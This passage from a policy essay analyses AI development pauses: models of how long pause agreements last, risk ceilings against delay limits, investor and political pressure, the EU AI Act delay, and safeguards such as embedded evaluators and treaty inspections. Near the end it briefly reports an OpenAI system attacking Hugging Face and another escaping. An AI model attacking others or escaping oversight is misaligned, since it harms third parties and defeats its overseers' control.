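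The same reasoning favours a fixed end date. On Gan's main figures, a country that started cheating after month 18.9 would need up to 6.89 months to catch up, so a pause planned to end by about month 26 would leave it too little time. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the country could still narrow the gap. Plan A's pause is more than twice as long, and would need much cheaper monitoring or some limit on the number of chips. If computing power stopped growing, the time a cheating country needs to catch up would stop shrinking.

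A pause of two years might achieve most of what a longer one could. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. But these figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country safely reaches AI better than any human expert. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it does so too, a 24-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

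### How far to trust the dates

Gan stresses that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are assumptions. He has no evidence for how much a government values survival or control, and nobody knows what it would cost to inspect another country's data centres for this purpose. A figure such as 18.9 months is therefore the result of one set of guesses, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

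How long the agreement lasts depends especially on the assumed risks. In the main example, governments think a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, half the risk in Gan's own simulations. If they believed the higher figure, the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, because joining the race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to join it believable, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carried only a 25% risk, the agreement would be worth so little that it would fail almost immediately.

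Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader is a victory in itself. In his model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. If all that matters is reaching that level first, this kind of cheating gains the follower nothing and the problem largely disappears.

More evenly matched rivals would have less time for a slowdown or pause. On the first day, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The two would never agree to pause at the assumed price of monitoring, but they could start a pause at half that price.

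His conclusion about direction is more reliable than his dates. As long as chips accumulate and the agreement's value stays the same, a country that watches only its rival's best model will overestimate its safety. Inspectors would need to respond faster in the second year than in the first.

### When a limit on risk conflicts with a limit on delay

A country that slows its own AI companies might want to promise both that the danger will stay below a fixed level and that the delay will be too short for a rival to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the country may be unable to keep both promises, depending on how productive safety research is.

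He uses figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month, which means three companies together can create at most a chance of just under 5% of catastrophe each month.

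Without any safety research, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the ceiling and enough to make catastrophe almost certain within weeks. Safety research would have to halve the hazard 5.84 times to bring it down to the ceiling. With every chip devoted to the work, each halving takes 2.94 months in Gan's model, so the research would take 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months.

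But the 2.94 months is a guess, fitted to the AI Futures Project's opinion of how much a well-regulated year would help. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the work takes 34.4 months and nobody can keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2/30). The true minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no chips for building the AI.

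Gan then looks for a plan that would work, and finds one in which the developer first spends a year on safety research alone. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the original 18-month programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Between 57% and 69%, he cannot say whether any plan would work.

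Customers would get no service for those 30 months. If the regulator could be confident of the full assumed productivity, a milder version would cut them off for seven and a half months and then give them 39% of the computing power. It is hard to imagine a government surviving either version. Gan calculates the loss to customers but doesn't consider whether voters or companies would accept it.

If safety research is less productive than assumed, the government has to break one of its promises. A risk ceiling that takes 12 months of delay to meet at the assumed productivity takes 25 months at half that productivity. The government would probably abandon the ceiling first, because a rival's progress would be fairly visible, while the risk would be an estimate on which experts disagree. A law could instead fix the share of computing power for safety research, which would make the length of the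 delay predictable but leave the level of risk uncertain.

### Pressure at home to keep going

Slowing down AI conflicts with the interests of investors, customers and chip makers, and the losses begin immediately. Scientific American reports that Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Investors expect enormous growth at that price, so a long pause would disappoint them, along with the many employees who hold shares.

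Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei revealed the six-week delay, although they had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. A longer pause would test investors' patience more. Investors also judge a public company's managers daily, and the same kind of judgement led clients to leave Julian Robertson's funds.

The timing of Anthropic's appeals has also made people doubt its motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

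A harsher version of this criticism is the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Amodei acknowledges that people have long accused Anthropic of it. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about the November plan. The charge is most plausible for audits and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the speed limit, because limiting the most advanced models would slow the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up. A rule that kept every company at its current level would be different, because the leader could keep selling the best product.

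Fear of China may be the strongest domestic argument against a slowdown, because it appeals even to people with no money in AI. Amodei shares this fear, and wants tighter export controls so that American companies can slow down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The chip maker Nvidia has much to lose from export controls, and Parekh says its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on China and freely available AI models.

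Gan's agreements paper offers some support for this strategy. Halving the rate at which a follower learns from the leader, for example through better security, would lengthen the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, would add 1.3 months. But he also finds that some domestic rules backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In his simulations, a cap on monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader near the end, when the rival's AI is most dangerous. People who fear China therefore have good reason to ask what kind of slowdown is being proposed.

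American rivals may be a more immediate worry for the companies than China. In the report by Scientific American, one sceptic says that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Musk has since supported Amodei's September proposal, at least in words. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers "may have to pace" AI to give society time to prepare.

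### How Europe postponed its AI rules

Opponents can delay a restraint before it begins, as they did in the European Union. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and was to require companies to meet strict rules from August 2026 for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. That November the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU moved the start to December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

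The Commission had a good reason for the delay, because the detailed technical standards were late and companies couldn't reasonably be expected to comply without them. It first proposed that the requirements begin once the standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the requirements won't take effect sooner even if the standards are finished early.

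The missing standards and lobbying by the companies that would have to pay both help explain the delay. The delay was also easy to arrange because the people the protections would help, such as job applicants whom a faulty program would reject, did not know they would be affected, and no official had to take away a protection that anyone already had.

The EU's delay is only a partial guide to frontier AI, because the postponed rules govern how companies use AI and would not have slowed the development of more capable models. The EU's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

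### What could hold a pause in place

A pause could fail for several of the reasons that ended earlier cautious strategies, and each of the main current safeguards addresses some of these reasons.

| Safeguard | Cause of abandonment it addresses | Cause it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A national law | Domestic rivals press ahead | Organised groups lobby to weaken it |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies cheat because rivals cannot see their progress | Leaders lose patience before the benefits arrive |
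| Outside auditors | A company's incentives shift and it judges itself leniently | Foreign rivals press ahead |
| White House Accord | Domestic rivals neglect basic precautions | Signatories' incentives shift, and they can withdraw |
| Inspections under a treaty | Foreign rivals cheat | A government decides it no longer wants the agreement |

A law would do the most to solve the problem between American companies. Anthropic could rewrite its own promise to pause in a day, while a law would make exceptions harder for everyone to get. But Congress can amend a law, as it did with its deficit limits. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. This would make restraint harder to undo, because companies that persuaded Congress to weaken the rules would still have to persuade California and New York. If Congress instead barred states from regulating,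 companies would only have to persuade Congress.

Embedded evaluators shorten the time a company can speed up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh found that this time is one of the main obstacles to voluntary restraint. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six members of METR's staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The evaluators could also tell the public what a pause had achieved so far, which would help leaders defend it. But they can only report what they find, and someone else would have to act on it.

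President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. SpaceX's participation is valuable because few of its staff supported the July statement. But an auditor can check only whether a company keeps its commitments, and these commitments would not slow any company down.

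A treaty would need inspectors or another means of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers two ways of checking that chips stay where a country says they are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if both countries let them in. Devices on the chips could instead report their own location, which would be less intrusive but technically harder. Large data centres are difficult to hide, as atmospheric nuclear tests were. Research on better algorithms needs less equipment and is harder to detect, like underground tests, so an agreement that limited only chips would leave some progress unchecked.

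Governments could start preparing now without agreeing to pause. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue between the United States and China to draw up shared guidelines and prepare verification measures. This would lower the cost of monitoring, which affects Gan's dates more than almost anything else. But even perfect inspections could not persuade a country to pause if it expects to gain more from racing. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1961, and China might be too if a pause would leave it permanently second.

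None of these safeguards compensates the people who would lose money. Canada's payments to fishers helped the cod moratorium survive its first six years, but no one has proposed similar payments for AI investors or for customers who might lose a service they depend on. Few voters would want to compensate AI investors, which gives those investors more reason to lobby.

### Whether there will be only one chance

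Some people who favour slowing AI worry that the public and politicians will tolerate only one brief slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than before. Such a pause might use up the political will for a better one and part of the lead over rivals, while chips pile up like "dry tinder" for a faster and more dangerous takeoff later. The author still thinks that even a naive slowdown is probably better than nothing, but expects much more from a well-managed one.

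On this view, it is better to prepare now and stop later, when researchers can study the dangerous systems directly. Bostrom also recommends this. Mowshowitz took a similar position on the July statement. Before an OpenAI system attacked another company that month, he thought forcing everyone to slow down would be premature, but he wanted governments to prepare for it because they would have no time to do so in an emergency.

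Häggström answered Amodei's plan by arguing that the driver in the fog needs to stop the car. If nobody knows how close the danger is, saving the only pause for the right moment risks missing that moment. Waiting also gives the industry time to grow richer and harder to restrain.

Political will for restraint may recover after a pause ends. OpenAI paused some training after its AI attacked Hugging Face in July, and paused again in September after another of its systems escaped. Many American cities closed their schools a second time during the 1918 influenza pandemic. After the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two years to agree on a narrower ban that lasted. In each case, a new danger or visible harm revived support. This is less reassuring for AI, because the catastrophe people most fear would leave nobody to try again.

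The claim that accumulated chips act as dry tinder is also uncertain. Gan's companion paper examines a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing, so its only effect is that chips accumulate. If the pause comes at the start of the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points, because developers afterwards pass more quickly through the most dangerous levels of capability. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because developers spend the year running a more dangerous model. These results assume that going twice as fast makes each month of progress only twice as dangerous. If speed adds more danger than that, for example because people have no time to notice mistakes, the extra chips could make even an early pause harmful. An agreement that limited chip production as well as training would avoid much of this problem, but chip makers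 would have a stronger reason to oppose it.
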